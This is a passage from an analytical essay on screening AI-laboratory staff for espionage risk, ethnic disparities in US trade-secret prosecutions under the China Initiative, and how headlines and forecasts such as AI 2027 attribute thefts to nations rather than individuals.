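Conduct is better evidence than access because it concerns what a particular person did. An alert for bulk uploads, which could have caught Linwei Ding, would work equally well whatever an engineer's nationality, provided the company sets the threshold in advance. If managers decide case by case, they may see a friend's upload as a backup and the same upload by a foreigner as theft. Monitoring conduct misses secrets shared in conversation, and it usually starts late because someone has to act before there is anything to notice.

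Undisclosed ties, such as Ding's second job at a Chinese start-up, can give an earlier warning. A laboratory can require everyone to report outside jobs, large gifts and money from any government, and it should worry when someone conceals them. An engineer who reports that an uncle works in a ministry lets the laboratory plan around the risk, but one who hides monthly payments from that ministry should have to explain why. The rule works only if employees can answer honestly without being punished. If they see a colleague lose a project after reporting a relative, they will stop reporting their own, and the laboratory will be unable to tell whether people hide ties out of fear or disloyalty.

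Laboratories seem to be doing some of this already. CTech, an Israeli news site, cites a Financial Times report that companies including Google and OpenAI had tightened security checks on new and existing employees for fear of foreign spying, particularly by China. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers should know how spy recruiters approach people, which is more useful than a list of countries. They may also bring habits from agencies that employ only citizens, so it is worth monitoring whom they check.

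In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners have their headquarters in restricted regions such as China. Chhabra called Anthropic the only leading AI developer with such a rule. Ownership is good evidence of control, because a majority owner can appoint a subsidiary's directors and tell them what to do. Officials have no such power over an engineer just because they share a nationality. However, the rule excludes private firms with no link to the Chinese state and admits a firm that is 49 per cent Chinese-owned. It also did not end unauthorised use, since Anthropic reported fraudulent accounts five months later. A company that loses access to Claude can still buy another model or change its owners, whereas a person excluded because of their birthplace has no way to change it.

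## Ethnic disparities in espionage prosecutions

Critics say the US Justice Department has for years focused its scrutiny on Chinese people, as a laboratory would if it checked only its Chinese employees. Their evidence comes from federal prosecutions since 1996 and from the China Initiative, a programme the department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Most of these cases involved industrial companies and universities, and few of the defendants worked at AI laboratories, so the record is better evidence of how American investigators choose suspects than of who steals AI secrets.

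### From stolen secrets to undisclosed ties

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, launched the China Initiative to prosecute people who stole trade secrets, hacked or spied for China's benefit. The Justice Department justified its focus on China by saying that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. Some of the resulting cases did involve spying for China. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

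But prosecutors increasingly charged researchers who had not told their university or an American funding agency about a job, grant or payment in China. One was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted of lying about his Chinese ties and hiding income from a Chinese university, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). Jeremy Wu, a retired federal official, measured the shift in a commentary published with Kim's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021). By August 2021 the Justice Department's website listed 71 China Initiative cases, and only 17 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that covers trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Only three of the 31 cases added since July 2020 included such a charge.

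Carol Lam, a former chief federal prosecutor in San Diego, suggests a reason in another of the commentaries. An initiative is expected to produce results, and John Demers, who ran the department's National Security Division, had told local offices that one case would be "great" and two "very impressive". Lam had seen similar pressure after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when task forces meant for large bank frauds padded their statistics with small thefts by tellers. An undisclosed job in China is likewise much easier to prove than a theft.

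An agency that pays for a researcher's time needs disclosure rules to learn whether another government is paying for the same hours. But universities and agencies had usually dealt with omissions themselves. Academics also have few secrets to steal, because their careers depend on publishing. Kim found that only 3 per cent of cases under the Act concerned academic or government research institutions.

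### The case against Xiaoxing Xi

One of the best-known failures came before the Initiative. In May 2015, FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-born American citizen and interim chair of physics at Temple University, while his wife and daughters watched at gunpoint. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of wire fraud, which carried up to 80 years in prison.

Prosecutors said that in four emails Xi had given colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", an American company's device for making thin superconducting films. He had signed an agreement not to share the design. The FBI had obtained his emails under a law on surveillance of foreign agents.

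The agreement and the emails were real, but the emails described a different device, one from Xi's own research that had been public for years. Investigators seem not to have asked anyone who knew the heater well enough to tell the two apart. Xi's lawyers did ask, and one of the heater's inventors was among the experts who said the FBI had the wrong device. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, saying only that new information had come to their attention.

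By then Xi had lost his post as chair and spent four months without access to his laboratory or students. He sued the government in 2017, and a judge dismissed most of the suit in 2021. Five scientific societies backed his appeal, according to *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* (Ambrose, 2022). In 2023 the appeals court let him pursue his claims against the government but not against the FBI agent personally.

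### The case against Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, researched advanced welding at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. The FBI took an interest in him after a tip that he belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan, through which China recruits researchers abroad. Hu told an agent about his ties to the Beijing University of Technology. The agent asked him to spy for the FBI, and Hu declined. Agents then watched him and his son, a first-year student, for 21 months without finding any espionage.

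In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. A 2011 law stops NASA from paying for joint work with China, and prosecutors alleged that Hu had hidden his Beijing post to obtain two NASA grants. Some of his university disclosure forms left the post out, but he had told the university about it on other occasions.

At the trial in June 2021, the agent admitted that he had falsely accused Hu of spying and had used false information to put him on the no-fly list. He also conceded that a presentation he had given university administrators was wrong to link Hu to the Chinese military. The university had dismissed Hu after seeing it. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and one juror later called it "the most ridiculous case". Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count, holding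 that no rational jury could find that he had meant to defraud NASA. Hu returned to his university job in 2022.

Investigators misread a technical document in Xi's case, but in Hu's they failed to prove the crime they suspected and charged him with a lesser one. Kim calls the second case a "pretextual prosecution" and compares it to the tax case against Al Capone. The tactic can be sensible when there is independent evidence of the larger crime. There was almost none against Hu, so the suspicion of spying rested mainly on his connections to China.

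### Why the department ended the programme

Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the Initiative and ended it on 23 February 2022. A month earlier, prosecutors had dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer accused of hiding Chinese ties from the Department of Energy, after an official there indicated that he had not needed to disclose them. In a speech published as *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), Olsen said that the Justice Department's actions had come from "genuine national security concerns", but that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. He replaced the Initiative with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

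Olsen said he "never saw any indication" that bias or prejudice had affected any decision, the Washington Examiner reported in *GOP rips Biden DOJ's decision to end Trump crackdown on Chinese espionage*. He also told reporters he didn't believe investigators had targeted professors by ethnicity, according to PBS's *U.S. drops name of Trump's China Initiative after criticism*.

Olsen's conclusion deserves some weight, because he could read files that outsiders can't, and a finding of bias would have made his decision easier to defend. But reading decisions one at a time is a poor way to detect a pattern. Each file might contain a good reason to investigate that person, even if nobody opened a file on colleagues of other backgrounds who had done the same thing. Olsen gave no figures in his speech that would settle the matter.

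Olsen also changed how the Justice Department treats researchers. His division would supervise cases against them, consider whether the researcher had intended to deceive and whether national or economic security was involved, and count voluntary corrections in the researcher's favour. The department didn't drop the cases already under way, which Olsen said he was "comfortable" with. One was against Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022, the trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction in 2024.

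### Attempts to bring it back

Several Republicans opposed the closure from the start. Grassley (2022) wrote to Olsen five days after the speech to express his "deep concern". The House passed a bill to revive the programme in September 2024, but the Senate didn't vote on it. A newer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), would establish a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Lance Gooden introduced it in February 2025, and it reached the full House on 15 June 2026.

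Ten days later, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on Chinese economic espionage (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, transcript, 2026). David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, cited an estimate that the theft costs about $600 billion a year. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that China steals American technology but called the Initiative "awful" and said it had harassed Chinese-American scientists. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, replied that he "totally" agreed on the need to distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese Americans.

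At the hearing, Khanna pressed Michael Lucci, whose organisation State Armor advises American states on foreign threats, about past social media posts calling for Chinese Americans to lose their citizenship. Legis1 described the exchange as the most contentious moment of the hearing.

John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to require specific evidence of conduct before agents open an investigation. He also wanted agencies to report how many investigations they open, how many they close without charges and how many cases they win. To support these requests, *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) relies largely on Kim's study and a database of Initiative cases compiled by the magazine *MIT Technology Review*.

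### What the Committee of 100 study counted

Kim, a lawyer, carried out the study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans that campaigns against ethnic profiling. The study covers the 190 cases, with 276 defendants, that federal court records list under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to September 2020.

Court records don't list defendants' ethnicity, so several people coded it from each defendant's full name, using Google and Facebook to settle ambiguous names such as Lee or Park. They classified 137 names as Western (including Hispanic and Eastern European names), 104 as Chinese, 25 as other Asian and 10 as Arabic or unclear. This method misclassifies some people, such as those who took a spouse's surname, but random errors usually make groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the differences between groups.

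The study's citizenship data are less reliable, because defendants were counted as American unless an indictment or press release gave another nationality. The study may therefore have counted some foreign nationals as Americans, which could affect one of its most quoted findings, that as many as one in three Asian Americans charged under the Act may have been falsely accused.

| | Western names | Chinese names | All Asian names |
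|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted of nothing, or only of offences such as false statements | 11% | 25% | 26% |
| Sent to prison if convicted | 51% | 80% | 75% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 62% | 22% | 31% |
| Denied bail | 1.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Justice Department issued a press release | 51% | 83% | 80% |

The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 16 per cent before 2009 to a majority since then. An earlier version of the study, Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), found a similar rise, from 17 to 52 per cent. The later version's figures imply that the number of defendants with Chinese names rose from about 19 before 2009 to about 85 afterwards, while the number with Western names fell from about 79 to about 58. Over the whole period, 31 people were charged with the more serious offence of economic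 espionage, and 81 per cent of them were of Chinese descent.

The sentencing gap is large, but the study couldn't control for what each person stole. Federal sentencing guidelines also recommend more time for someone who knew a secret would leave the country, and still more for someone who meant to benefit a foreign government. A fair comparison would match defendants by the value of the secret and its destination.

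The averages in Kim's study suggest that the harsher treatment had more to do with China than with looking Asian, though part of that could still be prejudice against Chinese people. Kim suggests that judges and prosecutors may punish other Asians more harshly because they look like a feared "Chinese spy". But if the ratio of Chinese to other Asian defendants was about four to one, as in the whole sample, the other Asians must have averaged well under a year in prison, less than people with Western names. About two-thirds of them would have received a summons, much like the Western group. These figures are rough because there were only 25 such defendants.

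Only one of 249 defendants released on bail fled the country. That defendant was a Chinese citizen, but 25 other Chinese citizens released on bail stayed. Judges may have been too cautious about granting bail, or they may have correctly detained the few defendants who would have fled.

Publicity can mislead the public even if every prosecution is sound. Suppose prosecutors charge 100 people with Chinese names and 100 with Western names, and issue press releases at the rates Kim found. Readers would learn of 83 defendants in the first group and 51 in the second, and would naturally conclude that Chinese people steal more. The department could fairly reply that theft for a foreign country is more newsworthy than theft for an American firm. Testing that explanation would require comparing press release rates only among cases with an American beneficiary.

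### What MIT Technology Review's database adds

Kim's study leaves out most Initiative cases because they didn't involve charges under the Act. In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published a database for *MIT Technology Review* that included some of the missing cases. The department had never defined an Initiative case, so they had to decide which ones to include. They combined its public list, including deleted entries, with court records and other official statements. Two days after they asked the department for comment, it removed 39 defendants from its list, including some whose cases had failed.

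Of the 77 cases in the database, 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act and 23 concerned research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties. The others included hacking and breaches of export controls. Yang told the House committee that the vast majority were research-integrity cases, which overstates the database's findings. Prosecutions did clearly shift toward research-integrity cases over time, however, and these made up 16 of the 31 cases brought in 2020.

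Of the 148 people charged, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. This is weaker evidence of ethnic bias than it appears, because the Justice Department chose the cases for their link to China, and people with family in a country are more likely to have dealings there. Useful comparisons would be the share of defendants in Iranian export cases who are of Iranian heritage, or the number of researchers not of Chinese descent who had undisclosed Chinese ties and were not charged.

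About a quarter of the defendants, 40 people, had been convicted. The share was low partly because 95 cases were still pending, and 71 of those defendants were abroad or in unknown places. Among the 53 whose cases had ended, about three-quarters had been convicted, many of lesser offences than prosecutors first charged. The Initiative's record against academics, where several prominent cases collapsed, was a greater weakness than its overall conviction rate.

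### What a failed case shows

Kim puts acquittals and dropped cases in a category called "possibly innocent or falsely accused". The summary omits "possibly" and describes people with Asian names as more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused of espionage". The data don't support this stronger wording. Prosecutors may drop a case because a judge has excluded evidence, a witness is abroad, or a trial would reveal a secret source. Even a judge's acquittal can mean only that the evidence fell short on one element, as happened with Linwei Ding's espionage counts.

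Yang's account simplifies the failed prosecution of Wen Ho Lee by omitting his guilty plea. Prosecutors charged Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, in December 1999. He spent nine months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for mishandling defence information. Judge James Parker apologised to him for the government's conduct. Lee had broken an important rule, but the government had treated him terribly and never proved that he spied for anyone.

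Treating a charge as proof of guilt is a worse mistake. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that approves federal charges, needs only probable cause and normally hears only from the prosecution. One indicted Xi although the central claim against him was wrong. To judge a failed case, a reader needs to know why it failed. Xi's failed because the alleged secret wasn't in the emails, which is about as close to proof of innocence as a dropped case can come. If prosecutors had dropped it to protect a source, whether he was guilty would have remained an open question.

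### Four explanations for the disparities

Bias is one possible explanation for these figures. Others are that China sponsors more theft, that many people of Chinese descent work in technical jobs, and that investigators find more crime where they look harder. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

The make-up of the workforce explains the least. Most people have no access to trade secrets, so the Asian American share of the US population, 7.2 per cent in 2020, is the wrong comparison. People of Asian descent hold about a fifth of American science and engineering jobs, which is fairly close to the 27 per cent of defendants with Asian names before 2009 but far below the two-thirds under President Obama. A proper test would compare defendants with people who had similar access at the same kinds of company. Workforce make-up also can't explain the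 jump around 2009, because the proportion of Chinese engineers did not triple that year.

Real differences in state-backed theft are more plausible. China has a large programme to acquire foreign technology, and its officials probably find compatriots easier to recruit. Prosecutors alleged that the beneficiary was a person or organisation in China for 46 per cent of defendants, an American one for 42 per cent and a Russian one for 1 per cent. These allegations partly reflect where investigators looked. Companies that automatically flag large downloads, whoever makes them, might provide an independent measure by establishing which downloads were thefts, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

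Selective detection could produce similar numbers, as in the invented laboratory that checked only nationals of one country. The FBI said during the China Initiative that it was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. AIP quotes Representative Judy Chu's complaint that the Initiative "starts with a suspect and then searches for a crime". An agency could test for selective detection of undisclosed ties by auditing a random sample of grant holders for unreported posts in any country, then comparing those who had omitted posts with those who had faced charges.

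The fall in defendants with Western names is some evidence of selective detection. Domestic theft probably didn't decline by a quarter after 2009, so the department may have moved investigators from domestic cases to Chinese ones. A 2016 law that let companies bring trade-secret suits in federal court might explain part of the fall, since companies then had less need of a prosecutor. Focusing on China may also have been reasonable, given the threat. Such a decision would have been aimed at China's government, but it mostly affected people with ties to the country.

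Biased suspicion means demanding less evidence against a Chinese suspect than against someone else in the same position. It could explain the gap in failed cases, because weaker evidence should produce more failures, but average failure rates can also differ without any double standard. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone they think a jury is at least 70 per cent likely to convict. Suppose also that suspects with Western names have mostly taken files to a nearby competitor, where witnesses are easy to find, and their average chance of conviction is 90 per cent, while suspects with Chinese names have more often sent files abroad, and their average chance is 75 per cent. Prosecutors would then lose 10 per cent of cases against the first group and 25 per cent against the second, despite applying the same standard to both. Shedd told the June hearing that trade-theft cases against China are hard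 to prosecute even when the evidence is overwhelming, which would also raise the failure rate without any bias.

A better test would compare the weakest cases that prosecutors chose to bring against each group, or have them assess files with names and birthplaces removed. The existing gap also rests on few people, as about 85 defendants with Chinese names had a final result in Kim's study. About 21 of their cases failed, whereas about 9 would have failed at the Western rate. The difference between the Chinese and Western groups is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the difference between all Asians and the Western group narrowly misses it. Margaret Lewis, a law professor who wrote a commentary for the study, notes that the gap closed under President Trump because more cases against people with Western names failed.

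Lewis asks whether the government can explain the gaps by something other than race or nationality. The government could try, because it has records of the investigations it opened and closed, while the public has only the charges. On the public evidence, a deliberate shift of attention to China probably explains much of the rise in charges. The failed cases are suggestive evidence of a lower standard. In the cases of Xi and Hu, investigators took ordinary academic contacts as signs of spying, which shows how such a standard could work in practice, though two cases can't show how often this happened.

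### The effect on scientists

In the summer of 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed nearly 2,000 academics and graduate students at 83 American research universities, in a project by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100. About 51 per cent of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of other scientists. Among scientists whose research with China had ended early in the previous three years, 79 per cent of those of Chinese descent and 27 per cent of the others said they had wanted to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative.

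*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 professors of Chinese descent, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers in the United States and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them, a rational response when a mistake on a grant form can lead to prosecution.

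Worried people may have been more willing to answer both surveys, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the gap between groups in Lee and Li's survey is too wide to dismiss for that reason. Neither survey shows that the fear was proportionate to the risk. Prosecutors charged a few dozen academics at most, but many others were investigated or lost their jobs without being charged.

Data on what scientists did are more informative than data on what they were considering. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions for ones abroad. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent. The Initiative may have sped up this trend, which began before 2018, but Chinese universities were also offering better jobs, and the pandemic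 disrupted the last two years. Yang links the Initiative to a two-year fall in new international students, though that fall began in 2016.

Ruixue Jia and colleagues came closer to isolating an effect in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024). They studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, which began pressing universities about scientists' foreign ties in 2018. Using the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021, they compared scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, the group with Chinese collaborators published less than the other group, and the gap was wider when the researchers took account of citations. The pandemic affected both groups, which strengthens the comparison, although China kept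 its borders closed for longer than most countries.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (2023) that the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans also fell after the Initiative began. This decline did little to protect American secrets, because the research was mostly open work that both countries could use.

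These surveys and studies cover universities, and their results may not apply to AI laboratories. A professor who stops working with a colleague in Beijing loses a lawful collaboration, whereas a laboratory would normally forbid an engineer to discuss its training methods with that colleague. Laboratory staff seldom apply for federal grants, so they run little risk of being charged over an incomplete form. They might still avoid reporting a relative's trouble with the police in their home country, or take a job abroad. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of AI laboratory employees.

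## How wording moves blame from a person to a nation

Most people learn about espionage cases from headlines and speeches rather than indictments, and a few imprecise words there can make one engineer's theft sound like the act of a whole country.

### How an account widens blame

When the FBI arrested Linwei Ding in March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* introduced him by his citizenship, as did Nover's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google’s trade secrets*, written for the news site GZERO. The Associated Press report on the arrest, Tucker's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024), began with his job. Both descriptions are true, but only his job helps explain the theft, because it gave him access to the files. Readers who see his citizenship first may still think it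 explains the theft.

The word "for" causes a different problem. After the verdict in January 2026, Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* named a country as the beneficiary, while Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* named businesses. Axios had some justification, because the jury had just found Ding guilty of economic espionage. But "for China" can also mean "on China's orders", which prosecutors never had to prove. After the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, Axios no longer had that justification, though "for Chinese companies" was still roughly right. Axios also wrote that Ding was accused of sharing the secrets with two Chinese firms, although prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that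 he had sent them to anyone.

Speakers widen blame much further when they name a people instead of a government. At a Senate hearing in February 2018, Marco Rubio asked Christopher Wray, then FBI director, about the risk from Chinese students in science and mathematics. Wray answered that he wanted the country to see China as "a whole-of-society threat". He was right that Chinese intelligence uses students and businesspeople as well as professional spies, but that describes whom a government recruits. A society of 1.4 billion people can't have a policy of theft the way a government can, and the phrase covers a Chinese student in Ohio regardless of what that student does.

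Officials also tend to treat an arrest as proof of guilt. In the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 announcement about Ding, Wray called the charges "the latest illustration of the lengths" to which affiliates of Chinese companies would go to steal American innovation. The same announcement ends with the standard reminder that an indictment is "merely an allegation". An unproven allegation can't show what one defendant did, let alone how a whole class of people behaves.

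The announcement of Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest at OpenAI has the same fault. In the US Department of Justice release, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, was careful to say that Alfozan "allegedly" hid a recorder. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the occasion to promise protection from "foreign threats". But the only charge, for recording conversations, doesn't require foreign involvement.

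### Comparing the Justice Department's headlines

The headline on Alfozan's arrest begins "Saudi National Arrested". The US Department of Justice headline on Ding's conviction begins "Former Google Engineer Found Guilty", and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California began its headline on Anthony Levandowski's 2020 sentence with "Former Uber Executive Sentenced". Levandowski was born in Brussels, but the announcement doesn't mention his birthplace or nationality, and readers don't need either to understand the case.

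The department called Ding a "Chinese National" in its headline about his arrest and a "Former Google Engineer" in its headline about his conviction. These headlines don't fit the theory that the department describes Americans by their jobs and foreigners by their nationality.

Levandowski's case began with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, which identified him by his job and included the word "alleged". This is some evidence against the idea that nationality matters more to headline writers at the arrest stage, when they have less to report. The arrest headlines for Ding and Alfozan omit "alleged", although a subheading on Ding's says "Allegedly".

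The headlines may also differ because different offices wrote them. The U.S. Department of Justice's public affairs office in Washington issued both of the headlines that begin with nationality, while federal prosecutors in northern California issued the other three. A local office may expect its readers to care more about Google and Uber than about geopolitics. Yet the Washington office also published *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, about Peter Williams, an Australian who sold his employer's hacking tools. That headline is a good model because it identifies Williams by the job that gave him access and the buyer as a "Russian Broker", without suggesting that the buyer was the Russian state.

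Two other headlines show how much a writer can imply by choosing among true descriptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Resident of China Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* is about Klaus Pflugbeil, a citizen of Canada and Germany who lived in Ningbo. Most readers would probably picture a Chinese citizen. The department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* is about Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China who stole technology for detecting missile launches. The office in Los Angeles could have stressed his connection to China in that headline but didn't.

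These eight headlines are not a sample, so they can't show that the department has a habit. A proper test would take every announcement of a trade-secret case over several years, record the stage of the case, the issuing office and the defendant's nationality, and check which best predicts the wording. It would also have to include cases the department never announced, because Kim found that the department publicised cases against defendants with Asian names more often.

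Newsrooms made the same choices in covering a chip-design case from Arizona. Guy Galanti, an Israeli citizen, was a senior manager at Green Technology Investments in Scottsdale, which refurbishes machines for testing semiconductors. The company had designed a way for the machines to find microscopic defects in wafers made of glass instead of silicon. Between January and August 2025, Galanti sent photographs, information and software for the design to a man who ran a competing Taiwanese company. The two hid this with encrypted messages and fake invoices. Galanti pleaded guilty in May 2026 to conspiring to steal a trade secret. In June, a judge sentenced him to time served, about nine months, and three years of supervised release.

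The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* led with the defendant's nationality, while the Arizona television station ABC15 called him a "Scottsdale man". Each outlet had an obvious reason to mention the defendant's connection to its audience. The newspaper's tags for the story, which include "espionage" and "Spy", are harder to defend, because he was helping a private competitor and the story mentions no government. Anyone who concluded from those tags that Israel had been spying in Arizona would be mistaken about both the country and the kind of beneficiary.

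Nationality belongs in a story when it is relevant to the alleged crime or the proceedings, for example if officials threatened a defendant's parents in the home country or if export rules barred the technology from going there. Alfozan's citizenship mattered in the argument over bail, but a reporter can explain that in the paragraph about bail without introducing him by his nationality.

### How outlets described Ding after the acquittal

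An unusually clear ruling in August 2026 upheld Ding's convictions for theft and overturned those for espionage. Reuters reported both points on the day of the ruling and said the theft was "to benefit two Chinese companies". The Next Web explained the ruling well but also wrote that prosecutors had never proved Ding "was working for China", which was true but was not the legal test.

By October, when the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up, some descriptions had become less exact. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News introduced him as an engineer "accused of intellectual property theft", which understates the case, because his theft convictions still stood. Further down, it correctly reported the jury's verdict, the dismissal of the espionage counts and the government's appeal. In *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, for the Taiwanese trade publication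 DIGITIMES, Hess (2026) wrote that Ding stole the technology "apparently to benefit Chinese firms". "Apparently" is a sensible hedge, since one of those firms was his own. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) also named a company, though "booked" is an odd word for someone a judge had just sentenced.

The worst description came from China Money Network, in a summary of a report by Voice of America's Chinese service. Two months after a judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage, the summary described him as convicted of it. A jury had convicted him, but the summary didn't mention that the judge had overturned that part of the verdict, which leaves readers believing the opposite of what the court decided.

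The established outlets mostly avoided "for China" once the espionage convictions no longer stood. Their mistakes were about what stage the proceedings had reached, which is easy to get wrong when a writer covering a new event copies background from an old story.

### The argument over the word "China"

Margaret Lewis, the law professor who later wrote a commentary for Kim's study, argued against the label in *Criminalizing China* (2020), an article about the Justice Department's China Initiative. She accepted that the Chinese government poses a real threat and that people who steal trade secrets should face consequences, but she objected to using "China" to connect the cases. The word can refer to a state, the party that runs it, companies based there, its citizens, or people elsewhere whose ancestors came from there. When officials say that "China" steals, anyone with a connection to the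 country can come under suspicion for what someone else with one did.

Lewis called this shared quality "China-ness". A person might have it because of nationality, birthplace, ethnicity or some looser tie, and she argued that the Initiative attached a criminal taint to people who had it. She asked whether a connection with China helped to justify punishment on any of the usual grounds, such as deterring crime or giving offenders what they deserve. It is hard to see how such a connection could justify punishment by itself. An engineer deserves punishment for what the engineer did, and a rival government's ambitions don't make the theft of a file for private profit any worse. Punishment can also deter the wrong people. If scientists conclude that having Chinese colleagues is dangerous, they will give up lawful projects, while an official in Beijing who was never at risk of arrest will carry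 on. Lewis recommended that the department drop the label and focus on the facts of each case.

The Guardian (2021) argued in an editorial about the case against Anming Hu that suspicion of Chinese people can hurt those who left China because they opposed its leaders. The newspaper added that such suspicion helps those leaders claim that foreign critics hate the Chinese people rather than object to the government's actions.

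Officials who favoured naming the country answered that the threat was the policy of a government that chooses which industries to dominate and funds programmes to bring in foreign technology. John Demers, who ran the Initiative, summarised the policy as "rob, replicate and replace", meaning that China takes a foreign company's technology, copies it, then pushes the company out of the market. In a 2020 speech, Wray said that nearly half of the FBI's active counterintelligence cases were related to China, as California Insider reported. He also corrected the impression left by his earlier remark, saying that by the threat from China he meant its government and the Communist Party, not the Chinese people or Chinese Americans.

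Vague language also causes problems, because a laboratory that hears only about "foreign actors" doesn't learn which recruitment programmes to ask its staff about or which investors to look into. Nor does it protect innocent people very well. Clayton's phrase "foreign threats" avoids singling out Saudis but covers every Canadian and Indian engineer at OpenAI.

The officials were right that the public should know which government is responsible, and Lewis was right that "China" is a bad way to tell them. "The Chinese government" is only two words longer and removes most of the ambiguity. The line between party, state and company can be blurred in China, which is a reason to describe how a company is tied to the state. A writer can say that a ministry owns the company if they know that, or otherwise just name the company.

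But better wording wouldn't have fixed the Initiative. Wray's distinction did little to help a professor whom agents investigated because of a position at a Chinese university. The bill in Congress would create a more accurately named "CCP Initiative," but investigators could still choose suspects by their Chinese ties.

### Theft in forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasters who predict thefts have to choose whom to blame for them. Two widely read forecasts about advanced AI include espionage, and both mainly blame China's leaders.

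Leopold Aschenbrenner published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He predicted AI systems as capable as human researchers by about 2027 and warned that the Chinese Communist Party would try to steal them. He also blamed the laboratories, writing that they were handing their secrets to the party "on a silver platter".

Part of Aschenbrenner's evidence was the arrest of Ding, whom he described as a Chinese national who had stolen AI code from Google to take back to China. He called the case "probably just the tip of the iceberg". Ding had not yet stood trial. A jury later confirmed the theft, and Ding did plan to use Google's technology in China, so Aschenbrenner's account of what happened was close to the truth. But the case turned out to be poor evidence about the Communist Party, and one known theft can't show how many unknown ones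 there are. Aschenbrenner's better argument was that a company that missed Ding's simple trick with a notes app would probably also miss a professional spy, whichever government employed the spy.

Gideon Futerman replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) that Aschenbrenner's essay turned AI into a matter of national security in a way that could help bring about the race it described. This is a fair worry, but it doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about Chinese intentions, and laboratories should fix weak security even if no race exists.

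*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, tells its forecast as a story about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Early in 2027, China's leaders order their spies to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The section's title, "China Steals Agent-2", names only the country, but the text attributes the order to its leaders. The thieves use the login of an employee who might be helping willingly, under threat or unknowingly. Later, new security-clearance rules push some foreign employees out of the company. One spy remains, described as "not a Chinese national".

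The story therefore blames a government for the theft without assuming that its agents share its nationality. The authors based it on estimates, from a separate security forecast, of how well laboratories could defend themselves and what a determined state could do. Those estimates may be reasonable, but they are judgements about ability and motive, so the story is not evidence that a real government has stolen a real model, or that a real employee might help.

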